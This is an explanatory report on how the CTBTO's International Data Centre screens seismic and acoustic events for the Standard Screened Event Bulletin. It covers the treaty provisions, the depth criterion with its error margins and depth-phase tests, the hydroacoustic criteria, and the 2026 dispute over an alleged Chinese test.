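# Event screening at the CTBTO: the agreed criteria and the Standard Screened Event Bulletin

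## What is event screening, and where does it fit in test-ban monitoring?

Event screening is an automatic step in monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the 1996 agreement that bans nuclear test explosions. The International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna uses seismic and acoustic waves to locate tens of thousands of events a year, most of them earthquakes. A program then compares measurements of each event with a few agreed criteria and leaves events that look natural or non-nuclear out of the Standard Screened Event Bulletin (SSEB), one of the centre's lists. States can receive both the full list and the shortened one, and are responsible for judging whether an event was a nuclear test.

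### The treaty and its institutions

Article I of the treaty, as published by Justice Canada, forbids each party to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, and requires it to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control. The article sets no minimum size, but the monitoring network has a practical one. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) recount in *CTBTO* that, during the negotiations, delegations compared rather notional network designs by how well each would detect a one-kiloton explosion.

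By August 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). It is still not in force because Article XIV requires ratification by 44 named states, those that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, The Korea Times, 2026). The same article reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny.

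The organisation that the treaty provides for cannot begin work until the treaty enters into force. To have the monitoring ready in advance, the signatories created a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, which is commonly called by the future organisation's name, CTBTO. Every state that signs becomes a member. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* describes two main organs: a plenary of all the signatories, and the Provisional Technical Secretariat ("the secretariat"), which opened in Vienna in March 1997 and does the daily work. Questions of verification go first to Working Group B, which consists mainly of technical experts from the states. According to Mayhew and Höfter's *Navigating the CTBTO*, the group usually meets twice a year for about ten days and aims to decide by consensus. In practice, a few unpersuaded delegations can delay a technical change for a long time. The IDC's operational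 manual is still a draft under the group's review.

The secretariat's data come from the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 are seismic and record ground motion. The 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously, and the 120 auxiliary ones send data on request. Another 11 stations listen for sound in the oceans, 60 record infrasound (sound in the air too low for people to hear), and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, half of them for radioactive gases too. *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, from Alaska Native News, reports that the network is about 90 per cent complete and that the CTBTO certified a new infrasound station in Antarctica on 5 October 2026. Russia's political withdrawal has not so far ended its technical participation. In *«Меня тревожит, когда государства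 допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview by Elena Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the commission's head, Robert Floyd, said that Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities and keeps its stations running and sending data to Vienna, where all 188 signatories have access to them.

The IDC is the part of the secretariat that turns these data into lists of events. On-site inspections will be available only after the treaty enters into force. For now, the data and the lists are the main things the system gives to states, which is one reason the contents of a list can matter so much to them.

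### From station signals to the screened bulletin

When a moderate earthquake occurs under the Pacific floor, its waves reach one station after a few minutes and others later. Each station also records wind, traffic, surf and the waves of other earthquakes. Within minutes of the data reaching Vienna, software searches each station's record separately for signals that stand out from the background and measures their arrival time, size, frequency and direction.

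The software then has the harder task of identifying which signals at different stations came from the same source, by searching for a single place and time that would account for all of them. More than 100 earthquakes occur on a typical day, so the candidates overlap. This stage produces a first automatic list, Standard Event List 1. The system then requests data from suitable auxiliary stations for the events on that list. It adds these data and the slower infrasound signals to make a second list, and late arrivals go into a third. During this processing the software also discards signals clearly unrelated to a test, such as those from airgun surveys at sea, lightning and aircraft.

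Up to this point, no person has looked at our earthquake. Analysts now review every event on the third automatic list. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the typical faults they find: events that never happened, two events merged into one, one event split in two, and missed events. Graham and Le Bras's *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* reports how much analysts corrected between 2000 and 2020. About half of the events on the third list did not make it into the analysts' final bulletin, while the missed events that analysts added came to about 17 per cent. Analysts also changed the timing of 47 per cent of the signals that belong to the bulletin's events.

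That bulletin is the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB). An event enters it only if at least three primary stations recorded it and a weighted count of its measurements reaches 4.6. Events that analysts consider real but that don't meet this rule stay on a longer working list. Over the same two decades, the working list had 818,394 events and the REB had 666,465, so about 19% of the events were excluded before any screening for natural origin.

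Screening starts after the REB is published. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham describe two fully automatic stages in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, a study that IDC staff presented in September 2025. First, a program calculates scores for each event, assigns it one of four categories and writes the result into the Standard Event Bulletin (SEB), which has exactly as many events as the REB. Then the program deletes the events in the category "screened out", leaving the SSEB. If our earthquake was deep enough, or its surface waves strong enough, it is deleted at this last step, but it remains in the REB and the SEB, where any state can still find it.

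| List | Who or what makes it | When | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 | Software | 1 to 1.5 hours after recording | First locations, from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| Standard Event List 2 | Software | 4 hours | Auxiliary seismic data and infrasound |
| Standard Event List 3 | Software | 6 hours | Late-arriving data |
| REB | Analysts | Daily, some days in arrears | Corrected, confirmed and newly found events |
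| SEB | Software | Immediately after the REB | Scores and a category for every event |
| SSEB | Software | Immediately after the SEB | Nothing; it omits the events screened out |

The delay for the REB was four to six days in 2008, according to CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*. That page also describes a separate stream for radioactive particles and gases, which can take up to two weeks to drift from their source to a station. Radionuclide samples have their own levels and screened bulletin. The rest of this report covers only the screening of seismic and acoustic events.

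The REB has grown with the network. It listed 18,218 events in 2000. Since 2009 it has listed between about 34,000 and 39,000 a year, except in 2011, when aftershocks of the Tōhoku earthquake off Japan helped raise the total to 44,761. In 2024 it listed 34,849, or about 95 a day. Screening removes roughly a third of the events, so a state that relies on the SSEB is still left with a little over 60 a day.

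### Why earthquakes and explosions leave different records

Coyne and colleagues note that all nuclear explosions since 1980 have been underground. A secret test would most likely be underground too, because sound and radioactivity would reveal one in the air or the sea. So the practical problem is mostly telling an underground explosion from an earthquake, and three physical differences between them help.

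Depth is the simplest screening criterion. Earthquakes start anywhere from just below the surface to hundreds of kilometres down, but nobody can drill a hole tens of kilometres deep to place a bomb. If the seismic waves show that an event began 100 km down, it was not an explosion.

Explosions also move the rock differently from earthquakes. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, whereas an explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions. Both send two kinds of wave, called body waves, through the Earth's interior. P-waves arrive first and squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S-waves arrive later and shake it from side to side. Slip along a fault produces strong S-waves, while an outward push produces mainly P-waves. CTBTO illustrates this with two records from a station in South Korea. North Korea's first nuclear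 test, in 2006, produced large P-waves and much smaller S-waves, while an earthquake in the same region in 2002 produced smaller P-waves and larger S-waves. The two sources differ in the proportion of P-waves to S-waves, because explosions also produce some S-waves when the rock around them cracks and when P-waves partly turn into S-waves at boundaries between layers.

The last difference is in the size and speed of the source, and measuring it requires two magnitude scales. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is based on the height of short-period P-waves, which shake the ground about once a second. The IDC calculates it from stations more than 2,000 km away. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) is based on slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface and take around 20 seconds per cycle. Both scales correct for distance and are logarithmic, so one unit is a tenfold difference in wave height.

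The patch of fault that slips in an earthquake is usually larger than the zone crushed by an explosion of the same mb, and the slip takes longer than the blast. A large, slow source with strong sideways motion puts more of its energy into long-period surface waves, so an explosion usually has a smaller Ms than an earthquake of the same mb. Coyne and colleagues called comparing Ms with mb the most effective technique the IDC had for telling the two kinds of event apart. Graham and Le Bras's figures for North Korea's tests show this pattern. The 2009 test had an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6, and the much larger 2017 test had an mb of 6.1 and an Ms of 4.9. They list no Ms for the first test, which had an mb of 4.1. A small event's surface waves can be too weak to measure, which makes the comparison impossible.

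### Screening out is not identifying

Event screening relies on evidence that an event could not have been an explosion. For example, an event 100 km down is too deep to be an explosion, but one 2 km down could be either an explosion or an earthquake. *IDC System Specification Document* (Harris and Lober, 2014), which Sandia National Laboratories prepared for the centre's software, gives the objective of screening as removing events that fit a natural cause or a non-nuclear man-made cause. The procedure does not test whether an event was a nuclear explosion or produce a list of explosions.

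The designers also allowed for uncertainty in the measurements. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC*, the report on the trial centre that preceded the one in Vienna, explains that the calculation includes error margins, so that an event is screened out only at a specified level of confidence. An earthquake with an estimated depth of 60 km, but a margin of error that reaches the surface, should therefore not be screened out on depth alone. This deliberately leaves more events on the list, because removing a nuclear test could be much worse than having an analyst spend time on an earthquake.

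"Screened out" means that the event is consistent with a natural or non-nuclear source by at least one criterion. This is a statistical finding and can be wrong.

"Not screened out" means only that the program could apply at least one criterion and the event met none. Many ordinary shallow earthquakes fall into this category, and so can a large quarry blast, which is an explosion. The SSEB also keeps events that the program did not test because they were too small (below mb 3.5) or the necessary measurements were missing. These outnumber the events it tested and kept, and a typical entry is a weak event about which screening has established nothing. But CTBTO describes the events in the SSEB as "potentially suspicious" and states that they include those "clearly identified as of human origin". Neither phrase fits the procedure that Villagrán and colleagues set out, because a score above zero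 removes an event and no score marks one as man-made.

Whether an event is a "violation" is a separate, legal question. Most explosions are chemical and lawful, and seismic waves alone do not show whether a blast was nuclear. The best evidence that it was nuclear is radioactive debris, which Coyne and colleagues call unequivocal, since some of the substances can come only from nuclear fission. Someone then has to establish who carried out the explosion. Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the question of non-compliance would go to the Executive Council, a body of states, which would also need at least 30 affirmative votes to approve an on-site inspection. Neither the council nor the inspections will exist until the treaty enters into force.

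North Korea's six announced tests show how much the terms differ. All six are in the REB, and nobody seriously doubts that they were nuclear explosions. But none violated the CTBT, because North Korea never signed it and it was not in force.

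## What does the treaty allow the secretariat to say about an event?

The secretariat may report what it measured and how closely an event matches the agreed signs of a natural or non-nuclear source, but it may not rule on what the event was. CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) sets out these rules in Part I of the Protocol, which contains the technical provisions and has the same legal force as the treaty's articles.

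### Scores from the centre, judgements from states

Paragraph 18 requires the data centre to give its products to every state party free of charge. The products are "without prejudice to final judgements" about the nature of any event, and those judgements remain the states' responsibility. A state may therefore call an event a nuclear test even though the program screened it out, or dismiss one that stayed in the SSEB.

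The United States reads the paragraph broadly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, an article-by-article analysis, gives the American position that the centre's conclusions are not an authoritative statement of an event's source. That follows closely from the text. The analysis adds that only states can judge compliance and that no decision elsewhere in the organisation constrains them. These claims are harder to reconcile with Article IV, which requires the Executive Council, after an inspection, to address any concern that a state broke the treaty.

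Paragraph 18(b) requires the centre to produce screened bulletins, with the aim of "characterizing, highlighting in the standard event bulletin, and thereby screening out" events considered consistent with natural or non-nuclear man-made phenomena. The centre therefore highlights events that appear harmless, and the paragraph contains no instruction to mark suspicious ones.

The treaty also requires the SEB to show numerically how far each event meets or fails the criteria. The SSEB leaves out both an event that barely meets the depth criterion and one that meets it by a wide margin, but a state can tell them apart in the SEB. Current practice falls a little short of "each event" because the program leaves many events unscored.

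A state that wants more than a score can ask the centre's experts to review an event in depth. Paragraph 19 requires them to do so, to improve estimates such as the event's location. Paragraph 20(c) also lets them help a state identify an event's source, using IMS data and any data the state supplies. All states parties may see the resulting analysis, but it counts as the requesting state's product, even if the experts conclude that the event looked like an explosion.

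### Annex 2 lists measurements but no thresholds

For the measurements on which screening relies, paragraph 18(b) refers to Annex 2 of the Protocol. The annex has a list for each monitoring technology:

| Technology | Measurements that screening may use |
|---|---|
| Seismic | Location; depth; ratio of surface-wave to body-wave magnitude; frequency content; spectral ratios of phases (separate wave arrivals, such as P and S); spectral scalloping (regular dips in the spectrum); first motion of the P-wave; focal mechanism (how the source moved); relative strength of phases; comparison with other events; regional discriminants |
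| Hydroacoustic | Frequency content; duration at different frequencies; spectral ratio; signs of a bubble pulse (the pulsing of gas from an underwater explosion) and its delay |
| Infrasound | Frequency content and dispersion; duration; peak amplitude |
| Radionuclide | Background levels of natural and man-made radionuclides; unusual concentrations of specific fission and activation products; ratios between such products |

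The annex gives no cut-off for any measurement. It names depth, for example, but does not specify how deep an event must be before the program removes it.

The lists bind the centre only loosely. Each one introduces measurements that "may be used", "inter alia" (among other things), so the centre can leave out listed measurements and add unlisted ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 2 to the Protocol* likewise notes that the list is not exhaustive. On this wording, a procedure that used two of the eleven seismic measurements would seem to comply as well as one that used all of them. The firmer requirements are that the criteria draw on the combined processing of data from all the technologies, and that regional criteria supplement the global ones where applicable.

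The thresholds belong in the Operational Manual for the International Data Centre. Paragraph 17 requires the manual to set out the screening criteria and procedures, which must be developed progressively. The Preparatory Commission writes the first version. The Conference of the States Parties, the future organisation's assembly of all members, must approve it at its first session.

### A state can set its own criteria

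Paragraph 21 entitles each state party to give the centre its own criteria instead of relying on the common ones. The centre must then apply the state's criteria regularly and automatically to any standard product. A government worried about one test site could ask for every event within 200 km of it, whatever the depth. The service is free, and the centre must also help states formulate their criteria. Under paragraph 22, it can install a state's own software to calculate measurements that the manual doesn't include.

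States must agree on one set of criteria for standard screening, and all of them receive the resulting bulletin, but a state can request national screening without anyone else's agreement. The output is that state's product, so a list of suspicious events in a neighbour's territory would be the requesting state's claim, not the secretariat's. Paragraph 21 requires the centre to send the results to the requesting state but, unlike the provision on expert analysis, has no clause making them available to everyone. Article IV also contains a general duty to share "any reporting products", but the text does not make clear whether this would include such a list.

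### How states could change the rules

Once the treaty is in force, the difficulty of a change will depend on where the rule stands.

| Text | What it contains | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operational manual | Screening criteria and procedures | The Executive Council, normally by two-thirds of its 51 members |
| Annex 2 | Measurements available for screening | No objection from any state; otherwise the Conference, by two-thirds if consensus fails |
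| Articles of the treaty | The ban, the institutions, inspections | An Amendment Conference: a majority of all parties in favour and none against |

Article VII sets out the simplified procedure for changing Annex 2. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General, the head of the future secretariat, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If it recommends adoption and no state objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. An unopposed change could take about a year.

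If a state objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. One state can therefore delay a change to Annex 2 but not veto it. An amendment to the treaty's articles, by contrast, fails if any state votes against it.

The simplified procedure can be used only for administrative or technical changes. Adding a seismic measurement to the list would probably qualify. Part I of the Protocol can be changed the same way, but deleting the words on states' final judgements would hardly count as a technical change. If states disagreed about whether a proposal qualified, the Conference would decide.

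Changing a threshold would not require any of this, because the thresholds are in the manual. The secretariat could propose a new value and the Executive Council could approve it.

### Why the present criteria are provisional

None of these procedures is available until the treaty enters into force. For now, the basis for screening is the resolution that created the Preparatory Commission. Under it, the commission must develop and test the data centre, run it provisionally as necessary, and prepare the manuals. An appendix lists "agreed standard event screening criteria" among the matters needing special attention.

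The commission's experts held a five-day meeting on event screening as early as June 1998, and it produced the UN's 13-page *Report of the IDC Technical Experts Meeting on Event Screening* (1998). Finishing a manual has taken longer, and the companion manual for the seismic network, CTBTO's *Operational Manual for Seismological Monitoring and the International Exchange of Seismological Data* (2004), still had "draft" in its title at its tenth revision.

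The treaty will enter into force 180 days after the last required ratification, and the Conference must hold its first meeting within 30 days after that. The Conference could then approve the screening criteria or ask for different ones. But Article IV requires the verification system to be ready at entry into force, before the Conference has met, so the commission has to put the criteria into operation without the Conference's approval. Every screened bulletin so far has used criteria that the Conference could still reject.

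The commission also limits who sees screening results. CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022) allows outside scientists working for the secretariat to use the data and products they need for a task, except bulletins that incorporate screening criteria. They could therefore receive the REB, but not the SEB or the SSEB.

### From a bulletin to an inspection

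If the treaty is in force and a shallow mb 4 event under a desert stays in the SSEB, nothing follows automatically. Only a state can take the matter further, and the secretariat cannot request an inspection itself. A state can ask the country concerned for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours, or ask the Director-General for relevant information the secretariat holds. The treaty encourages states to seek clarification first but doesn't require them to wait for it before requesting an inspection.

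A request for an inspection may rest on IMS data, a state's own technical intelligence, or both. It must give the event's estimated place and time, with margins of error, and the data behind the request. It must also propose an inspection area of at most 1,000 square kilometres. It need not include a screening score, so a state could request an inspection of an event that the program had screened out, or of one too small to enter the REB.

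The Director-General checks that the request is complete, informs the country concerned within six hours and asks it for an explanation, which it must give within 72 hours. He or she also passes on any other information that seems relevant, which could include the scores. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. Approval takes 30 affirmative votes, fewer than the 34 needed for the council's ordinary decisions of substance. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If the council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the council receiving the request.

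Screening could still influence the council's vote on an inspection. Members opposed to the inspection might cite a high score as evidence of an earthquake, and might even call the request abusive. If the council rejected the request as frivolous or abusive, it could make the requesting state pay for the preparations or suspend that state's right to ask for inspections. But under the treaty, a "screened out" result is not proof that a request was frivolous or abusive.

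### The dispute over 22 June 2020

The secretariat responded to a recent accusation without using these procedures. On 6 February 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled its seismic waves (Osugi 2026). The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed that finding (CTBTO 2026). Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement in rejecting the accusation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs 2026).

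Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that on 17 February a US official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75. In a second statement that day, published by CTBTO (2026), Floyd said that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion, and these data alone did not allow a confident assessment of their cause. Osugi finds it unclear why the first statement left out the two events. He also cites the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, which found nothing specific to explosions in the signals and could not rule out small earthquakes.

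Standard screening would not have tested either event at that magnitude. Floyd's first statement also reversed the Protocol's question by reporting whether any event was consistent with a nuclear test. Paragraph 18 doesn't forbid such wording, because it applies to the data centre's products and not to press statements. But the first statement gave China a stronger rebuttal than the data could support, since the network cannot rule out explosions that small. The second statement gave the measurements and left the cause open, which was closer to the role that the Protocol gives the secretariat.

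Floyd noted both times that the treaty has ways to deal with smaller explosions, but they are available only after it enters into force. Even then, one inspection could not have covered both estimated locations, because they are almost 60 km apart and an inspection area may not measure more than 50 km in any direction.

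## How do depth, underwater sound and regional waves screen an event?

The SSEB can exclude an event because it was too deep for a test, because of what the hydroacoustic stations recorded, or because its surface waves were too strong for its mb. The program also calculates a fourth score from the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at stations within about 2,000 km, but does not use it to screen out events. Villagrán and colleagues report that Working Group B made this decision at its 49th session because the score could screen out an explosion.

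### Why depth rules out a test

The depth criterion sets the limit at 10 km, much deeper than any known nuclear test. Cannikin, the largest American underground test, took place about 1.8 km down in 1971. An underground test needs a hole wide enough for the device and its cables, and the hole must be sealed to contain radioactive gas. The deepest hole ever drilled, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, reached 12.2 km after almost two decades of work, but it is only 23 cm wide and the rock at the bottom is at about 180°C.

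Measuring an event's depth is harder than choosing the limit. The location program has to calculate the event's depth and time together. Waves that reach distant stations leave the source steeply downwards. If the source were 10 km deeper, they would cross about 10 km less rock and arrive roughly a second and a half sooner at almost every station. But an event at the original depth that happened a second and a half earlier would produce nearly the same arrival times. A station close to the event could distinguish the two, because waves from a deeper source take longer to reach it, but IMS stations are usually too far apart for this.

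In many cases the data are not enough to determine an event's depth, so the analyst fixes it, often at the surface, and the depth criterion no longer applies. In *Development of Improved Capabilities for Depth Determination*, Fisk, Conrad and Jepsen examined 5,412 REB events above mb 3.5 from the second half of 1999. Only 2,228 of them, about 41 per cent, had an unconstrained depth, meaning one the program had calculated from the data.

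### The rule and its margin

The commission's technical experts recommended the depth rule in May 1999. The program screens out an event if

D − (2√s + k) > 10 km

where D is the estimated depth, s is the variance of that estimate and k is an extra allowance. The square root of s is the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth. Subtracting two standard errors gives a lower bound, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the true depth will be below this bound about 97.5 per cent of the time.

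The allowance k is needed because the variance understates the real error. The location program assumes a standard model of the Earth, but the rock under a region may carry waves faster or slower than the model predicts. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos mention in *Use of Depth Phases in Event Screening* that REB depths had significant regional biases when compared with other bulletins. The allowance was 40 km in an earlier version of the software. Comparisons with those bulletins showed that 20 km was enough, and the experts adopted that value as an interim measure. For an event with reliable depth phases, the surface echoes described below, k is zero.

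An earthquake with an estimated depth of 60 km, a standard error of 8 km and no depth phases has a margin of 2 × 8 + 20 = 36 km, so the lower bound on its depth is 24 km. That is 14 km deeper than the 10 km limit, so the depth score is above zero and the program removes the event from the bulletin. If the estimated depth were 40 km with the same standard error, the lower bound would be only 4 km and the event would stay. Even with a standard error of zero, the 20 km allowance would remain, so without depth phases the program cannot remove any event with an estimated depth of less than 30 km.

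Fisk and colleagues tested whether the margin is wide enough by checking it against 1,086 events for which the US National Earthquake Information Center had published depths based on depth phases. The whole REB margin lay deeper than the US depth in only three cases, or 0.3 per cent, while the design allows for 2.5 per cent. The rule would not have removed any event that the US list placed shallower than 10 km. However, this comparison was unlikely to expose an error at the depths that matter most, because very shallow events seldom have readable depth phases. Lists from Japan, China and southern California are probably a better check, since dense local networks can measure shallow depths. Across more than 1,600 events on those lists, 99.8 per cent of the REB margins agreed with the local depth or were shallower.

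In the 1999 sample, the rule removed 1,079 events, which was 20 per cent of all events above mb 3.5 and almost half of those with an unconstrained depth.

### Echoes from the surface

Some of the energy from a buried source travels upwards, reflects off the Earth's surface and reaches distant stations after the direct P-wave. Seismologists call this echo pP if it went up as a P-wave, and sP if it went up as an S-wave and became a P-wave at the surface. The deeper the source, the later the echo arrives after the P-wave. For a source 50 km down, pP arrives about 13 seconds after P, and sP about 19 seconds after. This delay does not depend on when the event happened, so analysts can use it to estimate depth without knowing the origin time. For a bomb 1 km down, the echo arrives so soon that it merges with the P-wave.

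Depth phases are often weak, and the tail of the P-wave can hide them. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos reported in 2000 that only about 11 per cent of events above mb 3.5 at the prototype data centre had depths based on these phases, a lower share than in other bulletins. Fisk and colleagues reported that about 88 per cent of REB events had no depth phases.

Analysts can also mistake something else for an echo. For an earthquake near Vanuatu on 27 April 1997, the REB gave a depth of 82 km, calculated from eight depth phases, while the American list gave 42 km. The echoes were real, but the analyst had marked their arrival too late at station after station. The error did no harm because both depths are far deeper than anyone can drill, but the same mistake with a shallow event could matter a good deal.

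To see how accurately these echoes can be timed, Jepsen and Spiliopoulos picked 200 of them from ten medium-sized earthquakes between 40 and 600 km deep. The times differed from predictions by 0.7 seconds on average, and in one event the scatter reached 3 seconds. Following this work, the rule accepts depth phases only if they pass four tests. Distances here are in degrees of arc along the Earth's surface, each about 111 km.

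| Test | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number | At least three pP or three sP | One misread signal cannot decide the depth |
| Clarity | Signal at least twice as strong as the waves just before it | Keeps out marks placed on noise |
| Moveout | Delay grows by at least 1.5 seconds for pP, or 1.3 for sP, between 25 and 100 degrees | Confirms that the signal behaves like an echo |
| Delay | More than 12.9 seconds for pP, or 19.0 for sP, at the nearest station beyond 25 degrees | Makes small timing errors unimportant |

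Moveout guards against deliberate deception. A state could fire two charges several seconds apart to make the second look like an echo of the first. But the second pulse would trail the first by the same interval at every station. The delay of a true pP echo grows with distance, and for a source 50 km down it is 1.8 seconds longer at 90 degrees than at 30. The delay test would not catch this deception, because two charges 13 seconds apart would pass it.

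An earlier version of the rule required only three depth phases and enough moveout. In 1998 it would have removed 138 events whose depth phases indicated depths between 10 and 50 km. None was shallower than 10 km, but with timing errors of up to 3 seconds, a shallow event could show 1.5 seconds of moveout by chance. The added delay test prevents the rule from removing any event whose measured depth phases imply a depth of less than 50 km.

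This makes the criterion much stricter than a limit of 10 km suggests. Of the 661 events with depth-phase solutions in the second half of 1999, only 128 passed all four tests, and these were about 2 per cent of all events above mb 3.5. An event confidently placed at 40 km by a dozen clear depth phases would fail the delay test. As Jepsen and Spiliopoulos describe the rule, the program could not then screen out that event on depth, although it could screen out an event with a rougher estimate of 45 km and no depth phases if the standard error was small.

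The tests can still accept wrongly marked signals, because they check whether the signals are consistent with an echo, not whether they are one. The delay test would not have caught the Vanuatu error, since the signals implied a depth of 82 km, which corresponds to a delay of well over 12.9 seconds. Fisk and colleagues found several more events with invalid depth phases that satisfied the criteria.

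### Attempts to use more of the echoes

Most later research tried to recover the good depth phases that these tests reject. Fisk and colleagues began with the moveout rule, which compares the nearest station with the farthest, so two bad readings can decide the result. They instead fitted a line through the delays at all the stations and tested whether its slope was positive with 90 per cent confidence, given the number of readings and their scatter.

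They tried this on 1,342 events with depth phases. The existing criteria removed 281 of them, or 21 per cent. The fitted line, combined with a pP delay of at least 6.1 seconds, removed 425, or 32 per cent, and the additional events were mostly 20 to 40 km deep. Some of the gain must come from accepting a shorter delay, so the two percentages don't measure the statistical improvement alone. The new method was also safer in some cases. One event passed the existing test with three scattered readings that were equally compatible with no moveout, the pattern two explosions would produce.

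A second approach was to find echoes that analysts had missed. Many IMS stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. A wave from a distant event crosses the sensors in a predictable order, while most noise differs from one sensor to the next. The F-detector, a technique from the 1970s, calculates the ratio of the shared signal to the remaining noise at each moment, so a faint echo can appear as a sudden rise in the ratio.

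Fisk and colleagues applied the F-detector to an mb 3.6 event on 4 February 2001 near Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. The REB had only pP readings for the event, and their moveout was too uncertain to count. The F-detector added sP readings and more stations, after which both kinds of echo showed clear moveout. The team studied seven such events near Lop Nor since the start of 1999. None had met the moveout criterion before, but five met it at 90 per cent confidence with the F-detector. Better depths would be most useful for events like these, because an unexplained shallow event near a test site is likely to attract attention. However, the technique needs tuning for each array. At one Norwegian array, noise from the North Sea reaches all the sensors in step and looks like a signal. The tail of the P-wave has the same effect after a large event.

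Neither method establishes that the signals came from an earthquake, so Jepsen and Spiliopoulos used a technique that compares the strengths of P, pP and sP. Slip on a fault sends stronger waves in some directions than in others, and these three waves leave the source in different directions. A computer can therefore try every orientation of the fault and the slip in steps of five degrees, a total of 93,312 combinations, and keep those that reproduce the observed strengths to within 33 per cent. The readings fit an earthquake closely if only a few combinations remain, but if none does, at least one reading is probably wrong.

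In a sample of 123 events between 50 and 100 km deep, this method would have screened out 57, compared with 55 under the existing tests. It made more difference for shallower events. The existing rule kept all 434 events with depth-phase solutions shallower than 50 km, but this method might have screened out 186 of them, which had 500 or fewer matching combinations. Fisk and colleagues thought it could more than double the number of events screened out through depth phases.

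The evidence for the method was still thin. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos chose the cut-off of 500 from the distribution of their own results, and in their smaller sample they could compare only one solution with an independent one, which agreed. They also left open whether an analyst who consistently confused pP with sP might still get a close fit. For screening, it would be more important to know how often two explosions or a misread explosion could match a fault by chance, which can't be measured from a sample of presumed earthquakes.

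### Listening for an explosion in the sea

The hydroacoustic criterion applies to events under the ocean and uses the sound they send through the water. Sound travels thousands of kilometres through the sea with little loss, because changes in temperature and pressure trap it in a layer around a kilometre down. Six of the 11 IMS hydroacoustic stations have hydrophones (underwater microphones) in or near this layer. The other five are seismic stations on steep islands, which record the ground vibration that the sound causes when it hits the coast.

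An explosion in the water puts its energy directly into that layer. A hydrophone records the explosion as a short, sharp signal containing both low and high frequencies. An earthquake starts in the rock, and its waves enter the water over a wide stretch of seabed. This sound swells and fades over tens of seconds or longer and has little energy at high frequencies. The entries on frequency content and duration in Annex 2 are based on these differences.

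The annex also lists the bubble pulse, which is more specific. An underwater blast creates a bubble of hot gas that expands until the pressure inside is well below that of the surrounding water. The water then crushes it, the gas rebounds, and each collapse sends out another pulse. For a chemical charge of W kilograms of TNT at a depth of d metres, the time to the first collapse in seconds is approximately

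T = 2.1 × W^(1/3) / (d + 10)^(5/6)

For a tonne of TNT at 100 m, this gives about 0.4 seconds between pulses. Two pulses that far apart reinforce some frequencies and cancel others, leaving regular peaks in the spectrum about 2.4 Hz apart. Earthquakes are not expected to produce this pattern. The absence of a bubble pulse is much weaker evidence, because the bubble from a large, shallow explosion can break through the surface before it collapses.

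The main reason for removing an event is the absence of the signal expected from an underwater explosion. A magnitude 4 explosion in open water should produce a loud, sharp sound on the hydrophones. If they recorded only the slow rumble of an earthquake, or nothing, the event was probably below the seabed.

This reasoning works only if the event was at sea. Every estimated location has an error ellipse, an area on the map that probably contains the true position. Villagrán and colleagues describe how the program labels an event "offshore" if the whole ellipse is at sea, "onshore" if none of it is, and "mixed" otherwise. An event placed 20 km off a coast, with an ellipse reaching 30 km in every direction, would be mixed. It might have happened on land, in which case a lack of underwater sound would not help identify its cause. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype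 IDC* records that the prototype centre was already testing for offshore locations in the 1990s.

Water depth matters too, because shallow water carries sound poorly over long distances. A missing explosion signal is also no evidence against a bomb placed in a shaft under the seabed. Drilling such a shaft would be hard from a platform on a shallow shelf and far harder under several kilometres of ocean. IDC's *Formats and Protocols for Messages* (2000) added MIN_WDEPTH_THRESH, apparently a minimum water depth, to the settings users could specify when requesting data. It also added MIN_NDP, which seems to be the minimum number of depth phases.

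The path from the event to a hydrophone must also be clear. Islands and continents block sound, and sound from a blast in an enclosed sea such as the Black Sea would not reach the ocean hydrophones. Coverage was also incomplete when screening began. Nielsen, Le Bras and colleagues report in *Advancements in hydroacoustic signal processing at CTBT IDC* that the stations were deployed between 2001 and 2007. In the early years, the absence of a signal was therefore weaker evidence in some parts of the ocean than it is now.

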